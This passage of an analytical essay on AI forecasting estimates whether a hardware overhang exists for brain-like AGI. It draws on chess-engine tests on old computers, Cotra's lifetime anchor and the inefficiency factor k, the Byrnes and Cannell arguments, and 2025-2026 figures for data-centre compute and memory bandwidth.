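Other results favour the gradual view. Measures of a single product feature, such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, counting small and doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for other measures. Nuclear weapons were a leap in power per kilogram but not clearly in the cost of a given explosion. This fits AI Impacts' 2018 argument that when people expect a large benefit, they spend more and more to reach it early, so the net value rises more smoothly than the technology. Neither of the two AI trends in the survey had a substantial jump. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stood out.

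### Old computers, new chess programs

Progress can follow a smooth trend even when there is a large overhang, and chess makes it possible to measure one. The August 2020 forum post *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates how well a modern chess program would have played on old machines. Its author used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest classical programs, which search through possible moves and score the resulting positions by rules. The author ran 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of Stockfish and a series of older programs, limiting how many positions each could examine, then used benchmarks from old machines to convert those limits into millions of instructions per second (MIPS) and approximate dates. The author put the error in the computing estimates at about 20%, and the dates could be off by up to two years.

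World chess champion Garry Kasparov had a playing strength of about 2,850 Elo points when IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997. Deep Blue had 30 processors and 480 chips built specially for chess.

| Program | Hardware | Approximate Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 2019 computer, about 100,000 MIPS | 3,400 |
| Stockfish 8 | Pentium II, 300 MHz, a common desktop chip in 1997 | 3,000 |
| Stockfish 8 | 486-DX4, 100 MHz, introduced in 1994, about 70 MIPS | 2,850 |
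| Leela Chess Zero | Pentium, 200 MHz | 3,000 |

The Pentium II figure comes from the same author's 2021 follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. With the right program, an ordinary desktop computer could have played at Kasparov's level in 1994, three years before IBM did it with a supercomputer. At its widest, Stockfish's advantage over the leading programs of each period was worth slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

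*Measuring hardware overhang* simulated old machines with more memory than was realistic. Its author acknowledged in the comments that the tests gave Stockfish a gigabyte, which was almost unheard of on a 486 at the time. Stockfish's advantage also shrank on machines slower than the 486, because a very slow computer can do little with any program. The author guessed that future chess programs would never gain more than a factor of a thousand on old hardware, though the experiment cannot rule out a better program that nobody has written.

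The result supports one premise of the overhang argument, because for years computers all over the world could have played far better chess with better software alone. But programmers closed the gap through many small improvements rather than a jump, as Christiano's argument predicts. Each new version replaced a slightly weaker one on machines that were already playing chess.

Whether general intelligence would follow the same course is much less certain. Chess programmers can test a small change by playing thousands of games, so they can easily find and keep small improvements. The experiment also counts only the compute used to run Stockfish, not the compute used to develop it on faster machines. This matters more for programs that learn. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a trained neural network, needed about twice Stockfish's computing power to reach 3,000 points on old hardware, not counting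 its training. The chess overhang is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a machine would need to learn from experience.

### Thorstad's objection and the replies to it

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticizes Bostrom's assumption that improvement keeps getting easier. He argues that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and that several familiar forces work against it. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, approved drugs per billion dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole computation runs only ten times faster. Energy, money and the size of atoms also limit growth.

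Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. The table below varies only how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises, and keeps the rest of the 18-month example, including its starting pace.

| Recalcitrance | Time for a thousandfold rise in intelligence |
|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | 18 months |
| Stays constant | about 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | more than 2,000 years |

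Bostrom supported the first row with the history of computing. He assumed that roughly constant effort had doubled computing power every 18 months. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, since the research needed to keep chips improving at the same pace rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

That figure weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests, because Bostrom's formula counts effort per unit gained rather than per doubling. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it rose about three-million-fold over that period, so the research effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If intelligence rose in proportion to transistor counts, recalcitrance would have fallen nearly as fast as Bostrom assumed, and the growth would still be explosive.

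Thorstad's case therefore depends mostly on the further claim that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing had brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The Stockfish experiment fits this pattern, since nearly 1,500 times as much computing power added about 550 Elo points. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply the expected odds by ten. A player 550 points stronger should take about 96% of the points in a match. The same improvement can look modest or overwhelming depending on the scale. General intelligence has no agreed scale, so neither Bostrom's formula nor Thorstad's objection can give a definite rate of growth.

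The best reply is that AI can change the world very quickly without growing explosively forever. Thorstad accepts that falling research productivity may not greatly hinder going a little beyond current knowledge, and notes that some models of rapid growth already include it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which progress is continuous. In that model, AI still goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

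A jump from an overhang requires even weaker assumptions about growth, because the copies in Shulman and Sandberg's argument run on hardware that already exists. Bottlenecks would still limit what the copies could do next, but would not prevent the first large increase in the number of minds at work.

Thorstad's criticism is stronger against Bostrom's suggestion that one clever insight could supply the software. Thorstad answers that Bostrom gave no evidence that this is likely, and the overhang argument doesn't give any either.

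## 2020 and 2021: Cotra's lifetime anchor and the dispute over its low weight

In 2020 Cotra gave a weight of 5% to lifetime compute as a guide to how much compute it takes to train advanced AI. In her report, she forecast when someone will be able to afford to train a transformative model, meaning, in Epoch AI's summary, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much training compute such a model would need with the algorithms of 2020, then projected how quickly better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets would make that amount affordable.

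The lifetime anchor is one of six hypotheses about the first quantity. It takes the 10^24 FLOP per lifetime implied by Carlsmith's central estimate and multiplies that by an inefficiency factor, *k*, which is the number of lifetimes' worth of compute an artificial learner needs to reach adult human ability. Cotra settled "somewhat arbitrarily" on a median of 1,000 for *k*, which gives a median requirement of 10^27 FLOP. The distribution had a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail toward higher compute.

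She then gave no probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP, about the amount used in the largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already. For the same reason, she discounted requirements between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, more heavily at the low end. These changes removed about 30% of the hypothesis's probability and moved its median to about 10^28 FLOP.

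Three other hypotheses assume a neural network with about ten times the brain's computing power that needs data at the same rate as existing networks. They differ in how long the network must wait for feedback, and their medians are about 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP (weights 20%, 30% and 15%). The remaining two hypotheses start from the size of the genome (3 × 10^33 FLOP, 10%) and from all the computation in evolution (10^41 FLOP, 10%). The last 10% of the weight covers the chance that every anchor is too low.

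Together these gave even odds of transformative AI by about 2052. The lifetime anchor hardly affected the date, since at a weight of 5% it added only about 2.5 percentage points to the chance that 10^28 FLOP would be enough. For the overhang argument, however, the value of *k* is crucial. At 2019 prices 10^24 FLOP cost about $10 million, so the cost of one training run varies as follows:

| *k* | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at 2019 prices |
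|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10^23 | $1 million |
| 1 | 10^24 | $10 million |
| 1,000 | 10^27 | $10 billion |
| 10,000 | 10^28 | $100 billion |

### The case for a large *k*, and the replies

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, argued for the top half of the table. He assumed that human intelligence comes from a particular learning algorithm, that this algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, that people could understand it although nobody yet does, and that someone will eventually work it out. He did not fully believe these assumptions and offered no evidence for them, claiming only that a huge overhang follows if they are true. Cotra's figures assume the algorithms of 2020, so she and Byrnes were partly answering different questions.

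Her first reason for a large *k* was how much data neural networks need. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, trained on 300 billion word fragments, which would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 needed about 200 lifetimes of experience, and AlphaStar needed 10,000. Larger networks do more computation per second and also need more data, so a network that does ten times as much computation per second takes roughly a hundred times as much computation to train.

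Byrnes replied that these are facts about deep networks, and that a different algorithm would have its own relation between size and data. One that worked like the brain's would presumably learn from about as much experience as a brain does, which is close to true by definition given his assumptions. The data requirements of GPT-3 and AlphaStar are good evidence about existing methods but weak evidence about an algorithm of another kind.

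They might still show that such an algorithm is hard to find. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), sketched what he thought was the best version of this objection. Work such as running a company or designing chips gives slow feedback, so an AI that learned more slowly than people do would make many expensive mistakes, and its skills might be out of date by the time it had them. Researchers have tried for decades to make machines learn from less data. Nothing suggests that this ability requires a brain-sized system, so if they have failed with small systems, they will probably also fail with somewhat larger ones. Kokotajlo thought the argument was good but was not convinced, partly because he suspected some of its premises were false.

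Someone who believes in an overhang can accept most of this objection, because it weakens the case for AI arriving early more than the case for a large surplus of hardware.

Cotra's second reason was commercial, and it counted against both low values of *k* and the anchor as a whole. Even with *k* at 1,000, the hypothesis implied a large probability that a training run costing between $30 million and $1 billion would have been enough to produce a transformative model. Many companies could have paid for such a run, but none had produced such a model. If the hypothesis were right, the value AI added to the economy could have jumped directly from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions. Cotra thought investors would have priced AI companies much higher if this were a real possibility.

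Byrnes answered that people cannot use an algorithm that does not exist. This seems right, and it removes the calculation's reason for cutting off the low end of the distribution. If the obstacle is an unknown algorithm, the absence of transformative AI that uses little compute is no evidence that the algorithm would need a lot of compute to run. The commercial argument still counts somewhat against his fourth assumption. Many people have a reason to look for an insight worth trillions of dollars, and each year they fail to find it makes it a little more likely that finding it is very hard.

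The third reason was a comparison of human technology with nature. In a brief survey, Christiano had found that artefacts typically take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts, and 10 to 1,000 times as much to run. Cotra likened training a model to manufacturing an artefact, so a *k* of 1,000 looked reasonable or even generous.

Byrnes objected that this counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's estimate is in FLOP, so it already includes the inefficiency of using silicon to do what neurons do. On the supercomputers Byrnes had in mind, 10^15 FLOP/s would draw about 200 kilowatts, ten thousand times the brain's 20 watts. Nobody would then multiply by another thousand, to get 200 megawatts, on the grounds that human artefacts are generally worse than nature. A reader pointed out that AI chips do about a thousand times as many operations per joule as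 Byrnes had assumed, which lowers the 200 kilowatts to about 200 watts, but his objection does not depend on the exact number.

Carlsmith's conversion from neurons to FLOP accounts for the extra compute needed to run a given algorithm on unsuitable hardware. But *k* also allows for engineers designing a worse algorithm than evolution did, which the conversion doesn't cover. Byrnes can leave this out because he assumes that the engineers have found the brain's own algorithm.

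Comparisons with nature are a poor way to estimate this second kind of inefficiency. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment quoted in *Open Thread 422* (2026), noted that Cotra's reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have produced much the same estimate in 2000 or 2040, however good the algorithms were at the time.

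### Why *k* might be below one

Byrnes's best guess was that *k* is well below 1, at least after programmers have spent a few years optimizing the algorithm. If a computer simulates every neuron of a brain as it learns, *k* is 1 by definition. But programmers who understood what the neurons were doing could write a program that did the same thing directly. A laptop multiplies two numbers in nanoseconds, but would take vastly longer to do it by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor.

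His neural example is a central pattern generator, a small circuit that produces a rhythm. Thirty neurons might pass a wave of activity round and round in a loop. One line of code can replace all of them:

*y* = sin(ω*t* + φ)

Here *t* is time, ω sets the speed of the rhythm and φ sets its starting point. Carlsmith's range for standard neuron models is 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, so simulating the thirty neurons would take between 3,000 and 30 million FLOP/s. A program that recalculated the sine a hundred times a second, at perhaps 20 FLOP each time, would need about 2,000 FLOP/s. The simulation could therefore take from about 1.5 to about 15,000 times as much compute as the program, depending on how detailed it is.

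Carlsmith's central estimate already assumes little computation per spike, so the possible savings are smaller than a comparison with a detailed simulation suggests. The formula also works because those thirty neurons do something very simple. Much of an adult brain stores what a person has learned, and there may be no short formula for a vocabulary or several hundred faces.

Byrnes makes a better general argument from the speed of chips, which he estimates are about ten million times as fast as neurons. A fast processor can simulate many slow ones by doing their work in turn, but slow processors cannot simulate a fast one, so programmers can use methods that evolution could not. This makes a *k* below 1 possible, but no one has shown how large the gain would be for the brain's learning algorithm, because that algorithm is unknown.

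Since 10^24 FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019, he concluded that training could plausibly (with a probability above about 25%) cost less than that. He excluded the first rough versions from this estimate. If the first version had a *k* of 1,000 and programmers later cut it to 0.1, the price of a training run would fall from $10 billion to $1 million on the same hardware.

### From the insight to industrial use

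Byrnes thought it equally plausible that getting from the insight to well-tested systems, trained by companies on an industrial scale, would take less than ten years. His precedent was deep learning. AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep networks popular, appeared in 2012, and by 2019 OpenAI had GPT-2, a language model with more than a billion parameters. In those seven years engineers built special chips and standard programming tools, and thousands of people learned to use them. Some of this work would have to be repeated for a new kind of algorithm, but the data centres, the investors and most of the expertise would carry over, so he guessed three to six years.

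The length of the delay in this precedent depends on the starting date. Epoch AI notes that researchers had proposed many of the successful deep-learning methods decades before 2012, but the methods became competitive only when computers grew powerful enough. Measured from the original ideas, the delay was much longer than seven years. If plenty of hardware were already in place, that cause of delay would be absent, which supports the shorter estimate. But the same history fits the overhang argument less well in another respect, because the ideas came before the hardware they needed.

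AlphaStar's training lasted 14 days, so a run ten times as large would take 140 days at the same rate. To fit thirty years of experience into that time, the algorithm would have to run about 80 times faster than real time. This would work only if the new algorithm could be spread over many chips as well as AlphaStar's was, which may be hard because chips exchange data much more slowly than they calculate. By one measure of communication between chips, the best supercomputers of about 2015 could not quite have kept up with one brain in real time. Byrnes thought this measure too pessimistic, because most connections in a brain are short. If each of 400 chips simulated a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres wide, most signals would stay inside a chip, and by his rough estimate the traffic between chips would be about a thousand times lower.

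A reader suggested getting round the problem by having many copies of the learner gather different experiences at the same time and then pool what they had learned, as present AI systems do in training. Byrnes imagined ten copies of a model with the mind of an eight-year-old. One reads about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, a third builds a virtual sandcastle, and an hour later a single model remembers all of it. Brains cannot do this, but they never had the chance to evolve it, so their inability is weak evidence about whether AI can. Byrnes expected the approach to work partly, but a learner still has to understand multiplication before exponentiation, and he did not know how much of a thirty-year education has to happen in order.

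He also expected the learner to get most of its experience from videos, books and virtual worlds, which a computer can play at any speed. Faster chips would not help if it had to spend tens of thousands of hours handling real objects through a robot, but he considered this requirement very unlikely. He thought one or two full-length training runs might be enough after many smaller experiments, because as far as he knew OpenAI had trained GPT-3 at full size only once. All this could add as much as five years to the development time.

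### What a newborn brain already has

Cotra gave a further reason for a large *k* that Byrnes's post does not address. Babies may be born with a rough idea of faces, how objects behave and how languages are built. A machine without this head start would need extra learning, or researchers would have to find out by trial and error how to build it in. Babies also have innate drives, such as curiosity and an interest in other people, that steer them towards useful experience. Lifetime compute excludes the compute evolution used to develop these traits.

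Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports that Yudkowsky thought the compute needed to train AI lies somewhere between the amount used by evolution and the amount used in a human childhood, and that new methods move AI towards the childhood end. These two amounts are so far apart that a small error about where AI falls between them would outweigh every other uncertainty in the calculation.

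The usual reply is that the genome is too small to list the connections of an adult brain. It has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, or 750 megabytes for the whole body. Storing one byte for each synapse in the brain would take at least 130,000 times as much. The genome can only hold general rules for growing a brain and changing it with experience, so the detail has to come from elsewhere, mostly from learning.

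Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compared the genome to the source code that researchers write before they train a system. Learning during life corresponds to the training run, and the adult to the trained model. In this comparison, engineers do evolution's job. He thought they were well suited to it because learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles and take so much computation to run that finding them by automated search is computationally demanding. Image classifiers, by contrast, take little computation to run and are far too complicated to write by hand. As far as he knew, people had designed every important learning algorithm, leaving at most some adjustable settings to a computer.

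That record is encouraging, but none of those algorithms learns as efficiently as a person, so it does not show that people can design one that does. The size of the genome does not show this either, because it limits how long the description of a newborn brain can be, and a short description can still be very hard to find, like a twenty-character password.

Cotra's genome anchor shows how large the difference can be. It assumes that a computer searches for about 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the genome, and that it takes years of simulated life to see whether a change to them helped. With a model running at 10^16 FLOP/s, trials of about five years and one trial for each parameter, the total is:

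10^16 FLOP/s × 1.6 × 10^8 seconds × 7.5 × 10^8 trials ≈ 10^33 FLOP

This is a billion times lifetime compute, even though the genome is small. She doubted that researchers could search this way, because existing methods spread their computation over far more parameters. She also pointed out that a similar search for a much simpler animal should already have been cheap. She estimated that about $2 million would have paid for a system a tenth the size of a mouse's brain that learned new video games within an hour, but nobody had one in 2020.

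If engineers understand how the brain learns, they can skip most of this search and leave out whatever a machine doesn't need. Byrnes noted that an AGI does not have to regulate a heartbeat or fear large spiders, and Kokotajlo suggested that much of the brain's inborn complexity may serve to make people want to reproduce rather than to make them cleverer. Kokotajlo added that evolution produces intricate designs even where simple ones would work. He gave the example of flight, where engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle at about the time the Wright brothers flew, while much about bird flight was still a mystery. He called this weak evidence, and the example also fits an overhang badly because working aeroplanes followed soon after the engines were good enough.

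It remains unclear why evolution took so long to produce a species that builds technology if the algorithm is simple. Byrnes argued that an algorithm capable of general intelligence also needs a large enough brain and a culture to learn from. Early humans had little reason to share ideas when nobody was listening, whereas an AI would have the whole written record from the start.

The drives are a harder problem. Byrnes expected programmers to write their own reward function, the part of a program that scores how well things are going, and to improve it by trial and error. But they may have to simulate most of a childhood to discover that a set of rewards produces an incurious adult. A thousand full-length trials would use 10^27 FLOP, as much as Cotra's median *k* implies for a single run. That compute would go toward finding a reward function, which would have to be done only once. Neither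 the size of the genome nor the length of a childhood indicates how many trials it would take.

### How the forecast has fared

Alexander revisited the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) and judged that most of its premises had held up. AI had improved mainly because companies trained it with more computation, as Cotra had assumed, and her projections of spending and chip prices were close. But her central date, in the 2050s, looked about twenty years too late.

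He traced most of the error to one number. She had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but by the measurements he cites, the gain was about 200%, or a factor of three. Her figure came mainly from a study of how much compute it took to match AlexNet. That was an easy target by 2020, and progress was much faster on hard tasks, where more remained to improve. Developers' combined gain from hardware and algorithms was a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 that Alexander attributes to the forecast. Gaining twelve orders of magnitude takes about twelve years at the faster rate and about twenty-two at the slower one.

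Cotra had been even more cautious about the lifetime anchor. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement only every three and a half years, and would cut it at most about a hundredfold this century, from 10^28 to 10^26 FLOP. At a threefold gain each year, a hundredfold improvement takes little more than four years. The measured gains make a fixed hundredfold limit look arbitrary, but they come from existing kinds of AI, so they do not show that training could need as little compute as a human lifetime.

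The review is a weak test of the 5% weight, because the forecast hardly depends on the lifetime anchor. Alexander found that dropping every anchor except the brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days would barely change the result. A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, argues that he was too kind, because estimating the compute that AGI needs was the hard part and Cotra got it seriously wrong. Training runs provide more direct evidence. The first model in Epoch AI's data to use more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. That is a hundred lifetimes on the central estimate, and Grok-3 was not an AGI, so *k* was more than 100 for the methods behind it. Cotra would have expected this, and Byrnes could readily accept it.

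Yudkowsky had predicted that some new paradigm would make calculations like Cotra's irrelevant, but Alexander found that none had done so by early 2026. The largest change he could identify came around 2024, when developers began to let models reason at length before answering, and he did not consider this a new paradigm. He gave Yudkowsky credit for a broader argument, that AI would arrive before the 2050s either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because people found something better in the meantime. So far deep learning has been succeeding without the new kind of algorithm that Byrnes's overhang requires.

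## 2023 to 2026: how many human lifetimes of compute a cluster now holds

Meanwhile, companies have built far more of the hardware that a brain-like algorithm would need. Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, took close to the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime to train, and PaLM passed that level in April 2022. Since 2020 the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. The largest training run Epoch knows of, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 500 lifetimes, or half of the 10^27 FLOP that Cotra's median inefficiency factor implies.

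A developer may have trained a model with more than 10^27 FLOP without announcing it. By Epoch AI's count, xAI's first Colossus data centre had the computing power of 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips in February 2025. That many H100s could do 10^27 FLOP in about ten weeks if they ran at 40% of their peak speed on low-precision numbers. Some outsiders guess that the largest models of 2026 used close to that much compute, but developers rarely publish the figure. When a company discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. If a brain-like algorithm scored well using little compute, this method would overestimate how much it had used.

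*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a statement by the AI company Anthropic that most of its leading Claude models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less, including the later stages of training. In a reply, forum user Vladimir Nesov said the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. Even so, Anthropic has access to some of the world's biggest data centres but has trained most of its recent models on a hundred human lifetimes of compute or less.

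### The largest data centres

An H100's peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on less precise 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit speed to convert other chips into H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the data centre of that name in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1.112 million H100-equivalents. The site, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), cost about $35.8 billion, and its computing equipment can draw 946 megawatts. Most such estimates start from satellite images of cooling equipment, but a company filing also lists this site's chips: 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, 110,000 of the newer GB300s, and at least 220,000 more GB300s in the latest expansion. The total is at least 440,000 processors, each worth about two and a half H100s.

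Colossus 2 is no longer the largest site by power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, at about 1,037 megawatts. But New Carlisle's chips do less arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists it at 818,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 1.019 million in November. A million H100-equivalents is therefore a fair round figure for the biggest sites now in operation.

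Since August 2024, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled about every seven months. The record for electrical power has doubled about every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing power has grown faster because chips now do more computation per watt. The first Colossus started up in August 2024 and reached about 100,000 H100-equivalents in early September. Running at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, Colossus at that size needed about seven hours to do a human lifetime of computation, and Colossus 2 needs about 38 minutes. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

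The world's total computing capacity has grown more slowly than the record. Chipmakers had sold about 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the amount they add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Its *Data Insights* gives a 2.6-fold rise in total capacity over a year.

One developer does not necessarily use a whole data centre for training. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and owners use many of their chips to serve customers or run experiments. The calculations below assume that one developer has a million H100-equivalents to itself.

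### What a million chips could train

A training run gets only part of a chip's peak speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, a million H100-equivalents supply 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The table also assumes a price of $2 per chip-hour.

| *k* | Training compute (FLOP) | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 × 10^22 | 50 seconds | $28,000 |
| 1 | 10^24 | 42 minutes | $1.4 million |
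| 1,000 | 10^27 | 29 days | $1.4 billion |
| 10,000 | 10^28 | 9.5 months | $14 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 10^30 | 79 years | $1.4 trillion |

These times assume perfect parallelism, which a single life of experience may not allow.

The assumed speed agrees fairly well with a separate estimate in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, 23 times a month. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so this comes to about 480 lifetimes a month. Fairwater had about 370,000 H100-equivalents at the time, which would give about 390 lifetimes a month under the table's assumptions.

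The price of $2 an hour is less certain, but we can check it against Colossus 2, which cost about $32,000 per H100-equivalent to build. Spread over four years of constant use, that is 92 cents an hour, and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about 10 cents. Two dollars is therefore about twice the owner's cost before staff and repairs, and a reasonable guess at what a customer might pay. A human lifetime of compute that cost about $10 million at 2019 prices now costs about $1.4 million to rent and perhaps half that to own.

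Current hardware determines which values of *k* leave an overhang, though it cannot settle the disagreement between Cotra and Byrnes over how high *k* is. Epoch AI finds that training runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, since a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. In nine months the million chips could do 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP, so a single site can now handle values of *k* up to almost 10,000, which was Cotra's median after her adjustments. If *k* were a million, hardware would be an obstacle as well as the missing algorithm, because a nine-month run would need about 106 million H100-equivalents, more than five times as many as chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

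An error in the estimate of lifetime compute would change every row by the same factor. Carlsmith's probabilities imply about a one-in-four chance that a lifetime takes more than 10^26 FLOP. At 10^26 FLOP, a learner as efficient as a person would need almost three days and $140 million. That amount of compute is still only a fifth of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4.

The table can also be used to estimate how long a search would take. Running a thousand trial childhoods to tune a reward function would take 29 days. But the kind of search behind Cotra's genome anchor, which needs 10^33 FLOP, would take about 79,000 years, and repeating the computation of evolution would take trillions of years.

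### One gaming chip

The first row of the table comes from Byrnes, who thinks even one of these data centres has far more compute than a brain-like algorithm needs. In 2023 he argued that a single gaming chip could run a human-level system. His example was Nvidia's RTX 4090, which does about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

Byrnes started from Carlsmith's estimate of how many spikes pass through the brain's synapses each second, but he thought the top of the range was too high and settled on 10^13 to 10^14. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per spike. Byrnes called 10^14 FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound" for the total, which works out to between one and ten FLOP per spike.

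The saving comes from not copying the brain neuron by neuron. By one theory, the cortex represents each item by switching on a small random subset of a large pool of neurons. A programmer could give each item a serial number instead. Cortical neurons also form narrow columns of about a hundred closely connected cells, and a program might need only one unit to compute what a column does. Byrnes cited a model of cortical neurons that uses only the logical operations AND and OR, with no multiplication. He acknowledged that nobody knows what the columns do, so these examples show how a program could need less compute than Carlsmith's estimate, but not that a brain-like learning program would.

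He compared the brain with a working system, GPT-3. He estimated that running GPT-3 twice takes about a tenth as many FLOP as the language areas of the cortex use in 0.3 seconds, and he thought the two did a vaguely similar amount of useful thinking. If so, the brain does not get unusually much out of each operation. A critic in the same discussion compared training compute instead. Language areas running at 10^13 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds use 10^22 FLOP, whereas training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23. On these figures, GPT-3 needs a tenth as much compute as the language areas to run and thirty times as much to train. Both comparisons treat GPT-3 as equal in ability to human language areas, which is generous to GPT-3.

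At 10^14 FLOP/s, a thirty-year lifetime comes to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the usual estimate. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that training would need a thousandth of the compute used by the leading runs of 2022. GPT-4 finished its main training in 2022, and a thousandth of its compute is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or a *k* of 0.02. A million chips would complete that training in less than a minute. One RTX 4090 at full speed would take seven and a half years, and a hundred would take about four weeks.

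This is a guess about an algorithm that nobody has written. Jacob Cannell, who agrees with Byrnes that the brain uses a simple, general method of learning, predicted in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) that AGI would need roughly the training compute of GPT-4, a thousand times Byrnes's later figure. On a million chips, that would still take less than fifteen hours and cost about $29 million. Cannell's more serious challenge to the overhang concerns the unit of measurement.

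### Memory and connections

Cannell, who has long programmed graphics chips, argues that counting FLOP leaves out the work of moving data. A brain stores the strength of each synapse in the synapse itself, where the computing happens. A chip keeps most of its numbers in separate memory and must fetch them before using them. Cannell estimates that thirty years of a brain's activity takes between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, plus the same number of bytes of memory traffic.

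Chips are much slower at fetching data from memory than at arithmetic. An H100 can read 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so it can do about 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. This matters little in ordinary training, because the chip fetches a parameter once and applies it to thousands of examples. But a single learner living one life faces only one situation at a time, so the chip would have to fetch each synapse's strength, use it once, and go on to the next. Its arithmetic units would be idle nearly all the time.

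A million H100s can together read 3.35 × 10^18 bytes a second. The next table is based on 10^24 bytes for a lifetime, the middle of Cannell's range, and on the assumption that memory traffic rises in proportion to *k*.

| *k* | Time if arithmetic is the limit | Time if memory traffic is the limit | Cost in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 seconds | 1.7 hours | $3.3 million |
| 1 | 42 minutes | 3.5 days | $170 million |
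| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 years | $170 billion |

Memory traffic makes every run about 120 times slower. If *k* is about 1, a run takes half a week, which hardly weakens the overhang because many companies would gladly wait that long for a human-level learner. If *k* is 1,000, a run becomes impractical on one site, although it looked easy from the FLOP count alone.

Newer chips do not close the gap. Nvidia's B200 reads 8 × 10^12 bytes a second from memory, 2.4 times as fast as the H100, but its arithmetic is also a little over twice as fast. Even if every processor in Colossus 2 had only a B200's memory, the site would have about the same total memory and bandwidth as a million H100s.

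Cannell suggested that the missing memory traffic might explain why neural networks with a brain's worth of FLOP had captured much of human intelligence but not all of it. He estimated that arithmetic exceeds memory traffic on such chips by a factor of 100 to 1,000. By that estimate, GPT-4's training moved 2 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^23 bytes, mostly below the range for a human lifetime, and Grok 4's moved 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^24, well inside it. If memory traffic is the right unit, training runs passed a human lifetime only recently, and any period in which the hardware was sufficient but the algorithm was missing has been much shorter than the FLOP figures suggest.

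Memory is a separate limit. At one byte per synapse, storing a brain's synapses would take 10^14 to 10^15 bytes. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so the smaller figure would require more than 4,000 cards. Bandwidth is less of a problem, but a critic of Byrnes calculated that running a model with 10^14 synapses in real time would still take about a hundred cards.

Byrnes replied that counting synapses probably overstates what the brain stores by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Ten neighbouring synapses may act as one connection, and neighbouring columns may hold much the same information. Synapses also do calculations, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses in a brain, though a computer could store it once. He asked anyone who believed the larger figure to say what all the extra information was about.

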